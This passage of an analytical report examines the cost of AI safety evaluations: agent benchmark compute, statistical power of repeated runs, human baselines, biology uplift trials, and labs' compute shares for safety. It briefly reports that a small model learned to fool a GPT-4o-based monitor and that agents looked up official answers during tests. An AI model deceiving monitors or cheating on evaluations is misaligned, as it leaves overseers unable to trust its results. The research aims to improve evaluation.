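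The $2,829 for GAIA is probably out of date. That run used OpenAI's o3 and got 28.5 per cent of the tasks right, while another agent got 57.6 per cent for $1,686. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, recalculated the leaderboard's costs from its token records and found 16 o3 runs logged at five times the price OpenAI later charged. If the GAIA run was among them, it would cost about $566 at the later price. In two other runs, stored text seems to have been counted twice, which raised one logged cost from $42 to $489. Such errors are unusual, since the median run's logged cost matched the recalculated one, but they inflate some of the most striking figures. A typical cost is more useful for planning, and Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, puts the median at roughly $800 to run one agent on the leaderboard's main tests.

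Testers now also let agents work for much longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, allowed between 5 and 100 million tokens per attempt and five attempts at each task. A model that fails on a small budget may only have run out of tokens, and testers could then dangerously underestimate its ability to attack computers. Performance in cybersecurity, hard mathematics and command-line work kept improving well beyond the usual limits, and newer models scored higher at large budgets. The 100-million-token limit applied to a simulated network attack with 32 milestones. At $8 per million tokens, with no discount and nearly all of them input, five full-length attempts by one model at this task would cost $4,000, or $800 each.

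### Why reliable results cost so much more

An agent may succeed at a task today and fail at it tomorrow. If it succeeds with probability *p* in each of *n* independent attempts, the standard error of its measured success rate (roughly, how far the measurement typically falls from the truth) is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Because *n* is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many attempts. Ndzomga gives a median cost of $3.26 per attempt on SWE-bench Verified Mini. For an agent that succeeds half the time, this gives:

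| Attempts | Standard error | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | $163 |
| 200 | 3.5 points | $652 |
| 800 | 1.8 points | $2,608 |

Comparing two agents takes even more attempts, because both scores are uncertain. Suppose two agents each succeed about half the time, and their true success rates differ by 10 percentage points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about 390 attempts from each agent. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,570 attempts from each, which costs $5,100 per agent.

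Running the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000 instead of $40,000. Averaging the eight runs would reduce the error from chance variation between runs by a factor of √8, or 2.8, but would not reduce the error from the choice of tasks. Suppose an agent scores 50 per cent on a test of 50 tasks. If it has a 50 per cent chance of solving each task on each run, eight runs cut the standard error from 7.1 points to 2.5. If it always solves the same 25 tasks and never solves the others, all eight runs give the same score, and the standard error in predicting its score on new tasks stays at 7.1 points. Real agents fall between these two cases.

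Repeated runs also show whether an agent is consistent, which can't be seen from an average score. The Hugging Face analysis cites a customer-service test on which an agent's success rate fell from 60 per cent in a single run to 25 per cent when it had to succeed in all eight. If the agent had had a 60 per cent chance of success on every task, the rate for all eight runs would have been 0.6<sup>8</sup>, or under 2 per cent. The agent must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and inconsistent on others, and only repeated runs could show which.

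The number of runs needed depends on the comparison. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, tested agents on four scientific tasks under hundreds of settings, five times each. In 42 per cent of the settings, a rerun changed whether the agent finished, and they concluded that a reliable comparison needs about five runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) studied coding agents on a single task and found that many more runs were needed, about 21 of each model to detect an upgrade and between 39 and 113 to tell rival agents apart.

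Most published rankings fall well short of this. Srinivasan and Menzies used seven of the leaderboard's tests to check whether paying more for the next-best agent bought a real improvement. In 27 of 35 cases, they could not tell from the data. On SWE-bench, the top agent cost $171 and scored 14.6 points higher than a rival that cost $34, but with only 48 shared tasks, even that gap could have been luck.

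Testing on more tasks does not always make model rankings much more reliable, because the best model with one scaffold may not be the best with another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) rates rankings from 0 to 1 by how far they reflect lasting differences between models. On Online Mind2Web, unlimited similar tasks would raise the rating only from 0.148 to 0.153. A tester who wants to judge the model itself therefore has to pay to test it with several scaffolds.

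Safety tests can also require many runs because the behaviour they look for may be rare. If an agent does something harmful in 1 per cent of its runs, there is still about a 5 per cent chance that 300 runs will all be clean. Ruling out a 1 per cent rate with 95 per cent confidence therefore takes about 300 clean runs, and ruling out a 0.1 per cent rate takes about 3,000. At $1.84 a run, these tests cost about $550 and $5,500. At $800 a run, the smaller test costs $240,000.

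### Cheaper tests and what they miss

Researchers can shrink question-and-answer tests much more than agent tests. A shortened version of HELM ranked models in nearly the same order with 100 to 200 times less compute, because most of the original questions added little information. Agent tests have far less to cut because they contain dozens or hundreds of tasks rather than thousands. Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that 30 to 70 per cent of earlier agents solved, since a task that every agent passes or every agent fails doesn't help rank them. This removes 44 to 70 per cent of the tasks, making the test about 1.8 to 3.3 times smaller (rounded to 2 to 3.5 in the Hugging Face analysis).

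The shorter test preserves the agents' ranking much better than it preserves their scores. That makes it useful to a buyer choosing between products, but less useful to a safety evaluator who needs to know whether a model has passed a danger threshold or can do the hardest tasks, which the filter removes. *MemRiskBench* (2026) found a related problem when it sampled tasks by type of risk. The sample covered the types but was poor at identifying high-risk models.

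Another approach is to spend more on testing the most promising agents. Srinivasan and Menzies simulated a method called successive halving, which tries every agent briefly, drops the worse half, and spends the remaining money on the survivors. On SWE-bench, it found an affordable agent that the data could not distinguish from the best one in 80 per cent of trials for $354, compared with $5,400 for testing everything. The simulation assumed that testers knew the cost of each task in advance, and the advantage shrank without that assumption. The method also yields little information about the agents it drops, so it cannot replace a safety test that every new model must take.

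Hardy and colleagues suggest instead spreading a fixed number of tasks over more kinds of test. They estimate that repeating the whole leaderboard would cost over $47,000, and that a balanced selection would rank models about as reliably for $19,000. Under a looser standard, about 14 tasks from each of the nine benchmarks would be enough, for $8,144. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass of a long software test cost over $2,200 with the most expensive of three models. It proposes predicting the result of a run before it ends. Stopping early would be risky when testing for misbehaviour that may appear only at the end of a job.

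Sharing the complete records of each run may save more than any of these methods. The Hugging Face analysis describes a company, a university group, an auditor and a journalist each paying to run overlapping tests, then publishing little beyond a score, and argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all compression techniques combined. For example, Kapoor and colleagues released all the leaderboard's logs, and Ndzomga, Hardy and colleagues, and Srinivasan and Menzies each drew new findings from the project's data without paying for the runs again. But old logs cannot show what a new model will do, and published answers can spoil a test. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent had looked up the official answer online.

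Testers could also save money by choosing cheaper agent set-ups, since higher spending often doesn't improve the score. Kapoor and colleagues found that asking models to reason more gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The most expensive model was among the best value for its accuracy on only one of the nine benchmarks. Larger budgets did raise performance in the UK study, but that study varied something different. McFadyen and colleagues let the same model keep working for millions of tokens and submit new answers, while Kapoor and colleagues changed the model or its reasoning setting. Testers who want to find the most a model can do therefore still need to let it keep working.

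### Does longer work cost more per hour?

As agents improve, testers need longer tasks to challenge them. The nonprofit METR (2026) measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. Horizons have grown quickly, and people who have analysed METR's data disagree about whether the cost of each hour of work has also risen.

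The argument that the hourly cost of AI agents has grown starts from the budget beyond which more spending barely lengthens a model's horizon. Dividing that budget by the horizon gave about $350 an hour for o3, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. The o3 estimate used the prices of o1, an especially expensive model.

The opposing case rests on what models spent on tasks they solved near the limit of their horizon, which was about 3 per cent of the human cost and showed no upward trend from one model to the next. The two methods give different results because a model's horizon depends partly on its successes at much longer tasks, and the budget has to cover those too. GPT-5, for instance, spent a median of $1.29 on the one- to two-hour tasks it solved, but needed a spending limit of more than $10 per task to achieve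 a horizon in that range.

The second method gives a better idea of what a finished piece of work costs. However, its main figure leaves out failed attempts, which an evaluator must also pay for and which can be expensive with models that reason at length. Even if the hourly cost never rises, testing becomes more expensive as tasks get longer. At 3 per cent of $120, an agent costs $3.60 for each hour the work would take a human. A test with 100 eight-hour tasks and five attempts at each would cost $14,400 per model. With 80-hour tasks, it would cost $144,000.

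Falling prices offset the rising cost of testing only when the tests stay the same, and safety evaluators mostly need to test new abilities. Using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, as they became larger and reasoned for longer.

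### Who can afford it?

Most of the academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey have no compute budget, and university groups in that position often can't afford these sums. Running six models through PaperBench three times each would cost about $171,000, nearly as much as the $200,000 that earlier examples assumed for a year of a researcher's work. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard shows that academics can do such work with outside help. Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and Princeton funded it, and OpenAI gave credits for testing its own models. Even so, the team left out the $20,000 run for lack of budget, and by April 2026 it had stopped adding new models so that it could work on reliability.

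For a well-funded institute, compute is a substantial expense but seems unlikely to force it to give up its main work. Epoch AI's $600,000 compute grant of July 2026 would pay for 15 sweeps like the leaderboard's, but fewer than two if each were repeated eight times. If the grant covers one year, it equals the cost of three researchers. It is less than 3 per cent of the general grant that followed in October, and less than a quarter of the $2.74 million that Coefficient Giving gave Epoch in March for tracking data centres.

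Labour can limit testing as much as compute does. Kapoor and colleagues say that setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before they built shared software for it. At $200,000 a year, a person-week costs about $3,800, so setting up nine benchmarks would have cost almost as much as the $40,000 sweep. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may delay measurements or skip some models because its capacity is limited, even though AI companies have given it model access and tokens. Researchers must also pay human participants when they compare agents with people.

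The combination of long tasks and many repeats would strain institutes' budgets. Testing ten new models a year on the 80-hour tasks above, with just one scaffold, would cost $1.44 million, more than twice Epoch's compute grant.

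## What does human data cost, and when is it the larger bill?

An 80-hour task is one that takes a skilled person 80 hours, which researchers usually establish by paying people to attempt it. People's measured performance on the tasks set to a model is called a human baseline. Safety researchers also pay people to write test questions, rate models' answers, try to get past models' safeguards and take part in experiments. They study records of how people use AI in practice too, but most of those records are not for sale.

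### Writing questions and rating answers

In 2024, METR's *Bounty* offered outside contributors $200 for a full written specification of a test task. For a finished task, it offered three times the estimated cost of hiring a person to complete it, plus a bonus if the task suited METR's needs especially well. If that person earns $100 an hour, an eight-hour task costs $2,400 to commission and a 40-hour task costs $12,000, before any bonus.

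Paying contributors by task length gives them a reason to exaggerate it. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes how the contributor had to recruit someone to test a task for HCAST, METR's main collection of software tasks, and both of them earned more if the tester reported more hours. METR's data listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. The contributor then repeated METR's analysis without any estimated times and got almost the same overall trend, so the errors seem to have done little harm at the time.

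Rating answers costs more when the rater has to be able to do the work than when anyone can judge the result. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), maintainers of one of METR's own code repositories graded 107 attempts by three models to resolve issues in it, with grades from "needs a fundamental rewrite" to "ready to use as it is". The paper doesn't give the maintainers' hours or pay, but at an assumed ten minutes per attempt and $100 an hour, the grading would have cost about $1,800.

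### What baselines have cost so far

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, sets seven research engineering problems with a limit of eight hours each. Experts made 71 attempts, which took up to 568 hours, or about $57,000 of work at $100 an hour. Hugging Face puts the cost of the chips for one pass through all seven problems at $140 to $840. A person who used the full eight hours on each problem would earn $5,600 at the same hourly rate.

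Kwa and colleagues needed far more. They used over 800 baselines, totalling 2,529 hours, on tasks from RE-Bench and HCAST and some very short ones. One of the paper's authors, replying to the HCAST contributor, said METR had already spent over $150,000 on baselining, plus additional money on bounties and infrastructure. People made 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and 286 succeeded. If nearly all the baselining money went on those tasks, each success cost more than $500.

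Some of the failures came from the way METR paid. Contractors earned bonuses for succeeding, so they had reason to guess, or to give up early on a hard task and move to an easier one. Often, fewer than half of the attempts at longer tasks succeeded. METR calculates a task's length from successful attempts only, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

The time a task takes also depends on who does it. Contractors working on issues in METR's own code took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. In one case, a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a contractor needed 81. A contractor baseline therefore measures how long capable newcomers take, and an insider baseline for the same task would be quite different.

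### A baseline for 1, 8 and 40 hours

METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, a job advertisement, offers $100 an hour plus two bonuses. Anyone who completes a task gets $50 for each hour it takes people on average, and the fastest person gets another $100 for each of those hours. If three engineers all complete a task in about the average time, METR pays $300 in wages, $150 in completion bonuses and $100 in speed bonuses for each hour the task takes.

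For the model, take the earlier low estimate of $3.60 for each hour the work would take a person.

| Three attempts each | 1-hour task | 8-hour task | 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $300 | $2,400 | $12,000 |
| Bonuses | $250 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Human baseline, total | $550 | $4,400 | $22,000 |
| One model | $11 | $86 | $432 |

People cost about 50 times as much as the model here. The model's cost estimate leaves out expensive failures, and nobody knows whether it holds for 40-hour tasks. But even if each of the three attempts at the longest task used 100 million tokens at $8 per million, together they would cost $2,400, about a ninth of the human cost.

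METR pays for a baseline once but pays for model runs every time a new model comes out, so compute's share of the total grows over the years. METR runs each model six times on each task, and at $3.60 an hour, the total cost of these runs would match the cost of the baseline after about 25 models. Human data is therefore the larger bill for a new set of long tasks, but compute overtakes it if researchers keep using the set on many models.

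Few task sets stay useful for that long. METR released an expanded set in January 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period through February, already describes the set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost every task in it.

### Why the human bill keeps rising

Once models can do the eight-hour tasks, evaluators have to buy longer ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that leading models' time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. If human baselines have to lengthen at the same rate, the cost of each one grows about sevenfold a year at constant wages, and cheaper tokens do not reduce it.

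Failed attempts add to the cost. If half of the attempts at the 40-hour task fail, and the people who fail also work the full 40 hours, getting three successes takes six attempts and costs $34,000 instead of $22,000. Each attempt also takes a working week from someone who could probably earn well elsewhere.

So far, METR has responded mostly by estimating human times rather than measuring them. Its January 2026 update increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the number with measured human times fell from six to five. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The extra tasks still lowered the upper end of the margin of error for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

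A set of 100 forty-hour tasks would cost about $1.2 million to commission at METR's 2024 prices and $2.2 million to baseline, assuming that every baseliner succeeds. Running one model on the set six times would cost about $86,000. METR said in its *Progress Report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. Commissioning and baselining this one set would take about two-thirds of the $5 million for one line. Donations would therefore buy long baselines that an evaluator now goes without, provided that enough experts are willing to do the work.

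### Trials with developers

A baseline measures what people can do without AI. To measure what AI adds, researchers run controlled trials that compare people who have AI with people who don't.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers for METR's study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Each developer listed tasks on a project they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and earned $150 an hour, so the work cost about $74,000. Onboarding, calls and interviews took under five hours per developer, adding at most $12,000. The researchers also labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand to see how the developers had spent their time.

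The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, although they had expected it to make them 24 per cent faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. Surveying them instead of running the trial would have cost much less but given the wrong answer.

When METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer AI tools, it recruited 57 developers, collected over 800 jobs and cut the pay to $50 an hour. If the jobs again averaged two hours, the work cost roughly $80,000, about as much as before for three times the data. But the data was much worse, because many developers refused to take part rather than do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed held back some jobs for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

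The developers who were also in the first trial now seemed to be 18 per cent faster with AI, but the margin of error ran from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the developers and tasks likely to benefit most from AI were missing from the trial.

Higher pay might bring some of these developers back. Paying $150 again would have raised the cost of the work to about $240,000, and METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials at higher rates. But METR attributes the problem mostly to developers' higher expectations of AI and only partly to the pay cut. As AI improves, developers give up more by working without it, so this kind of data will probably keep getting more expensive.

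### Trials with novices

AI companies and governments worry that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices attempt five laboratory tasks that model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. All had internet access, and half also had the leading models of mid-2025. The study ran 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and the average participant attended 37.

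That is about 22,600 hours of people's time. The participants received an hourly wage and a completion bonus, but Hong and colleagues do not give the rate. At $20 an hour, for example, wages alone would have come to about $450,000, not counting the laboratory and its staff. The AI cost far less. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens, which would cost at most $56 at Claude Fable 5.2's output price. The study's funders included Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity grant-maker, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies.

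Only 5.2 per cent of the group with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all the tasks, AI appeared to make success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The team had planned for success rates of 19 and 40 per cent. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

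An 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference would take about 315 people in each group, by the usual formula and the same one-sided test. That is four times as many, and their wages at $20 an hour would come to nearly $1.9 million. Trials of rare successes, like tests for rare misbehaviour, are expensive because they need many runs, and here each run is a person who has to turn up for eight weeks.

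Trials on a computer are much cheaper. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on screen, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The 47 who could program typically did one task each, so their part took about 600 hours at most. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and on three of four tests they beat experts who had only the internet.

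This study also served as adversarial testing, in which people try to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The participants included experienced adversarial testers, and 89.6 per cent reported little difficulty in getting information with dangerous uses. Most of those who did the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, at a rate Zhang and colleagues do not disclose. The laboratory trial could not test safeguards in the same way because its models ran without their safety classifiers.

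The two trials used models of about the same age but had very different results. The on-screen trial tested knowledge and reasoning, which the models were good at. The laboratory trial also required people to keep cells alive and handle equipment, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A funder who paid only for the cheaper on-screen trial would have concluded that AI had turned novices into near-experts. On this question, the laboratory data was worth the extra cost, even though the trial turned out to be too small.

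### When a model can do the work instead

Models already do a good deal of the work that researchers used to pay people for. Zhang and colleagues used models to sort the novices' written answers. The author who gave METR's baselining costs says Claude wrote many of the one-step tasks that METR uses to measure older models. METR's staff attempted all 71 draft tasks and dropped the five that more than one person failed.

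How much automated grading saves depends on the model. Each paper in PaperBench, the replication test, has about 416 grading criteria. An expert who spent a minute on each would take about seven hours and cost about $700 at $100 an hour. According to Hugging Face, OpenAI's small o3-mini model grades a paper for $66, while the larger o1 would cost about $830. Using o3-mini therefore saves around 90 per cent, but o1 would save money only if the expert took more than about 8.3 hours.

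The biggest savings come from replacing human baselines with model estimates. METR (2026) had a model estimate how long each job in 5,305 records of coding sessions from seven of its staff would have taken without AI. If the average job would have taken an hour, paying people $100 an hour to redo them all would cost about $530,000. Having a model read all the records at $8 per million tokens would cost about $850 if each were 20,000 tokens long. Epoch AI similarly uses three models to estimate how long an engineer would need to reproduce each change in OpenAI's public Codex code.

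But these are untimed guesses about how long people would take. METR's method gave time savings of 1.5 to 13 times for the seven staff, and the researcher who tried it believes the real productivity gain is substantially lower. There is good reason for caution, because developers in an earlier trial misjudged even the direction of the effect.

Model-written data is least trustworthy when researchers are studying the models' own mistakes. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, and the model that grades it has similar gaps and misses six in ten of those errors. The measured error rate will be 4 per cent. Grading ten times as many answers will narrow the margin of error around that figure without bringing it closer to 10 per cent.

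Something like this could easily have happened in the laboratory trial. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and a grader with the same gaps in its knowledge might have approved them. Hong and colleagues instead measured what the novices had made. A model could not have replaced the novices either. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so a simulated novice would have made the danger look greater than it was. Deliberate deception is also a risk. METR reports that a small model trained against a monitor based on GPT-4o learned to fool it.

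A modest amount of human work can correct for shared errors. In the example above, an expert could check 200 answers at six minutes each for about $2,000. The expert should find around 20 errors, about eight of which the grading model will have caught, and the researchers can then adjust the rest of their results. METR uses a similar method to look for cheating in its tests. Models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then check them.

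### Records that money cannot buy

AI companies own the most useful records of real-world AI use. Researchers could use the companies' usage logs to measure how often agents misbehave on real jobs, and their training records to see what a model received rewards for. But companies have promised their users privacy and regard their training methods as trade secrets. A donor probably couldn't offer enough money to matter much to a business with billions of dollars in revenue.

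Outsiders get some of this information by asking AI companies for it. METR's plan for assessing the risk that these companies lose control of their models relies partly on information METR requests from them, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in its pilot *Frontier Risk Report*. Donations can pay staff to request and analyse the information, but the companies decide what to share. To stay independent, METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

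Researchers can also collect records from volunteers, as METR did with its seven staff. Even records that researchers pay for may not be shared. For example, METR told the developers in its first trial that it would not share their screen recordings outside the organisation. Volunteers also supply too few records to reveal rare events. If an agent does something dangerous in one session in a million, there is about a 1 in 190 chance that any of 5,305 records will contain it. A company whose agents run 100 million sessions would have about 100 cases in its logs.

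## How much computing power do AI companies give to safety research?

AI companies also keep most records of how they divide their compute private. These records matter to donors because a company may already be paying for the research that a donation would fund. The most detailed public figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Safety work took about 6 per cent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research carried out by AI took about 12 per cent.

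The 6 per cent covers one week at one company and leaves out the compute that serves customers. The economist Li Gan points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) that it also relies on best-effort labels. Anthropic itself cautioned that the share does not measure its whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). The share also leaves out delays made for safety. Anthropic says in its registration statement, which a company files before selling shares to the public, that it has delayed releases so that safety measures could keep up.

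So far, regular, audited figures have only been proposed. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants companies to report how they divide compute between AI research, safety research and outside customers, and to let third parties check the reports. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give an example of such a report, with illustrative figures of 64 per cent for capability research and 4 per cent for other research.

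### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had already secured to controlling AI systems much more capable than people, over the next four years. It set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote at the time that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it 20 per cent.

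OpenAI's pledge fixed an amount of compute in 2023, so even if the company had kept it, that amount would soon have become a small part of its total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. Twenty per cent of the earlier figure is 20,000 chips, or 1.2 per cent of the later one. The promised amount may have been larger, because the compute OpenAI had "secured" could have included chips still on order.

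In the more recent White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor what their models can do and how well aligned they are, with independent auditors and a board committee overseeing the work. Gan notes that the accord sets aside no compute for safety research.

### Why counting papers doesn't help much

Safety publications are easier to count than the computing power used for safety research. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and used a language model to judge from each title whether the work was about safety. Safety's share of publications fell at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI, contrary to what their reputations would suggest.

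The analysis counts every publication equally, which it acknowledges is its main weakness. A post on OpenAI's blog and a paper in DeepMind's index can represent very different amounts of work. Anthropic's decline might also mean only that its product teams have started to publish more.

Paper counts are an even worse measure of compute. The main experiment in one safety study described earlier cost $5.35, while another study had a $476,000 computing contract, yet each counts as one paper. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their capability methods secret, so safety could easily make up a larger share of their published papers than of their computing power.

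### Where does safety research end?

Even an auditor with access to every log would have trouble calculating a single figure for a company's safety share, because some research improves both safety and capabilities. Training a model to stop cheating on programming tasks, for example, makes it safer and also a better product. Larsen and Dean would count this work as capability research, because they put anything that improves capabilities in that category, even if it also improves safety. The team doing the work might well call it safety research. If a company spends 5 per cent of its research compute on pure safety work and 10 per cent on mixed work like this, its safety share is either 5 or 15 per cent, depending on how the mixed work is classified.

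Running a monitoring system is another borderline case because it protects people but is not research. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed over a billion decisions by its AI agents in August 2026, and that its live monitoring system blocked about 0.002 per cent of them. Larsen and Dean put the programs that check for misuse in a separate category.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary between capability research and other work is too fuzzy for any definition to classify everything correctly. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research, since a company facing a limit would have a strong reason to relabel its projects. That makes sense for enforcing a limit, but using the same approach to measure safety research would underestimate it.

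Companies may not keep the records needed for either approach. Anthropic runs its compute as one pool and plans it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to the registration statement, which Gan quotes.

### What share have people proposed?

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024) that at least a third of AI research and development budgets should go to safety and ethical use. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed rules for how companies divide their compute once AI can fully automate software engineering. Companies would have to use at least 70 per cent to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, which leaves 5 per cent for making models more capable.

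These proposals are shares of different totals. The table makes them comparable using two assumptions: that research takes 60 per cent of a company's compute where the source gives no split, and that a third of a budget means a third of the compute.

| | Share of all compute | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | 3.6% | 6% |
| Bengio and colleagues' minimum | 20% | 33% |
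| AI Futures Project's minimum | 25% | 83% |

The AI Futures Project tries to avoid the problem of classifying research by proposing that companies must publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. However, companies might keep their most advanced code out of the experiments, which would make the findings less useful. The group therefore suggests starting with a minimum of about 5 per cent of compute, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent it all on capabilities, and raising the minimum once the rules seem to work.

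None of these percentages comes from an estimate of how much safety research is needed. The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) bases its figure on an analogy with nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 per cent of capital costs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, instead proposes slowing development and using the time gained for safety research.

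The AI Futures Project itself doubts that fixed shares are the best way to gain time, because most of the extra months come early, while models are still fairly weak. It would prefer a legal limit on the risk each company creates per month, though it concedes that such a limit depends on the assessors' judgement and would be easier for a government to abuse.

Compute freed by restricting capability research may not go to safety research. In Larsen and Dean's example, cutting capability research from 64 to 19 per cent of compute raises customers' share from 19 to 51 per cent, while other research gets only 11 per cent.

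### Who should give up the compute?

Gan uses a model to examine whether a company should take extra compute for safety from customers or from capability research. The model covers a period of rapid progress that begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top experts at almost everything. In the reference case, the company gives 50 per cent of its compute to capability research, 45 per cent to customers and 5 per cent to safety. Its compute doubles every six months, and the period lasts 18 months.

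Capabilities advance at a pace given by

pace = research productivity × √(capability research's share × total compute)

Productivity rises tenfold over the period because better models help build their successors. Because the pace of research scales with the square root of compute, halving capability research's share reduces the pace to 71 per cent of what it was. Since total compute keeps growing, the company finishes after 22.1 months instead of 18.

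Safety research builds up knowledge at a speed of

½ + ½ × √(safety's share / 5%)

where 1 is the speed in the reference case. Half of the learning happens without dedicated compute, for example when the company studies models already in use. Raising safety's share from 5 to 14.8 per cent makes learning 36 per cent faster.

Knowledge reduces every later danger by the same proportion. After 18 months at the reference speed, the danger is 21 per cent of what it would be without that knowledge, and at the faster speed it is 12 per cent.

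The risk that people permanently lose control of AI has two parts. One part grows with every month that a model of a given capability is in use, and the other comes from each advance in capability. Slowing capability research increases the first part and doesn't change the second, but it also gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each advance. In Gan's baseline, the extra knowledge outweighs the added monthly risk, so moving a unit of compute to safety reduces risk by 25 per cent more if it is taken from capability research than if it is taken from compute used to serve customers.

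Taking compute for safety research from customers reduces their service now, while taking it from capability research makes them wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes available once capability research is finished. Each percentage point taken from capability research delays its completion by 0.11 months.

The loss from that delay depends on how much of the freed compute customers can use. If they can use all of it, their share jumps to 95 per cent at the end of the period, and a delay does a lot of harm. Gan finds that taking compute from customers then does less harm than taking it from capability research. If customers can never use more than 45 per cent, they lose little from a delay, and capability research should give up compute too. The answer changes when customers' final share is 63.5 per cent.

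Gan limits customers' losses to 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the period. Within that limit, the company can hold safety's share of compute at 14.8 per cent throughout, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent. A better schedule lowers it to 51 per cent by giving safety more than a third of all compute at the start and reducing that share to 5 per cent by the time capabilities are halfway to the endpoint.

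Starting early helps because knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later. Customers also lose less at the start, when the company has less compute and its models are weaker. Letting the schedule cut capability research as well lowers the probability by less than one more percentage point.

### How much of this depends on assumed numbers?

Some of Gan's results follow from the model's structure. Taking compute from customers never delays a capability, while taking it from capability research always does, so which source is better depends on how much is lost through the delay. Gan also proves that capability research eventually becomes the better source as customers are left with less compute, provided that taking compute from capability research still removes at least a fixed fraction of the risk that taking it from customers would remove. The proof relies on each unit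 of compute becoming more valuable to customers as they have less.

The fall from 75 to 51 per cent depends on assumed numbers. The 75 per cent comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example". Gan then chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would lower the risk to 40 per cent, based on another number from the same example. Gan therefore assumes that safety research works well. With a starting risk of 25 per cent, the best schedule lowers it to 14 per cent.

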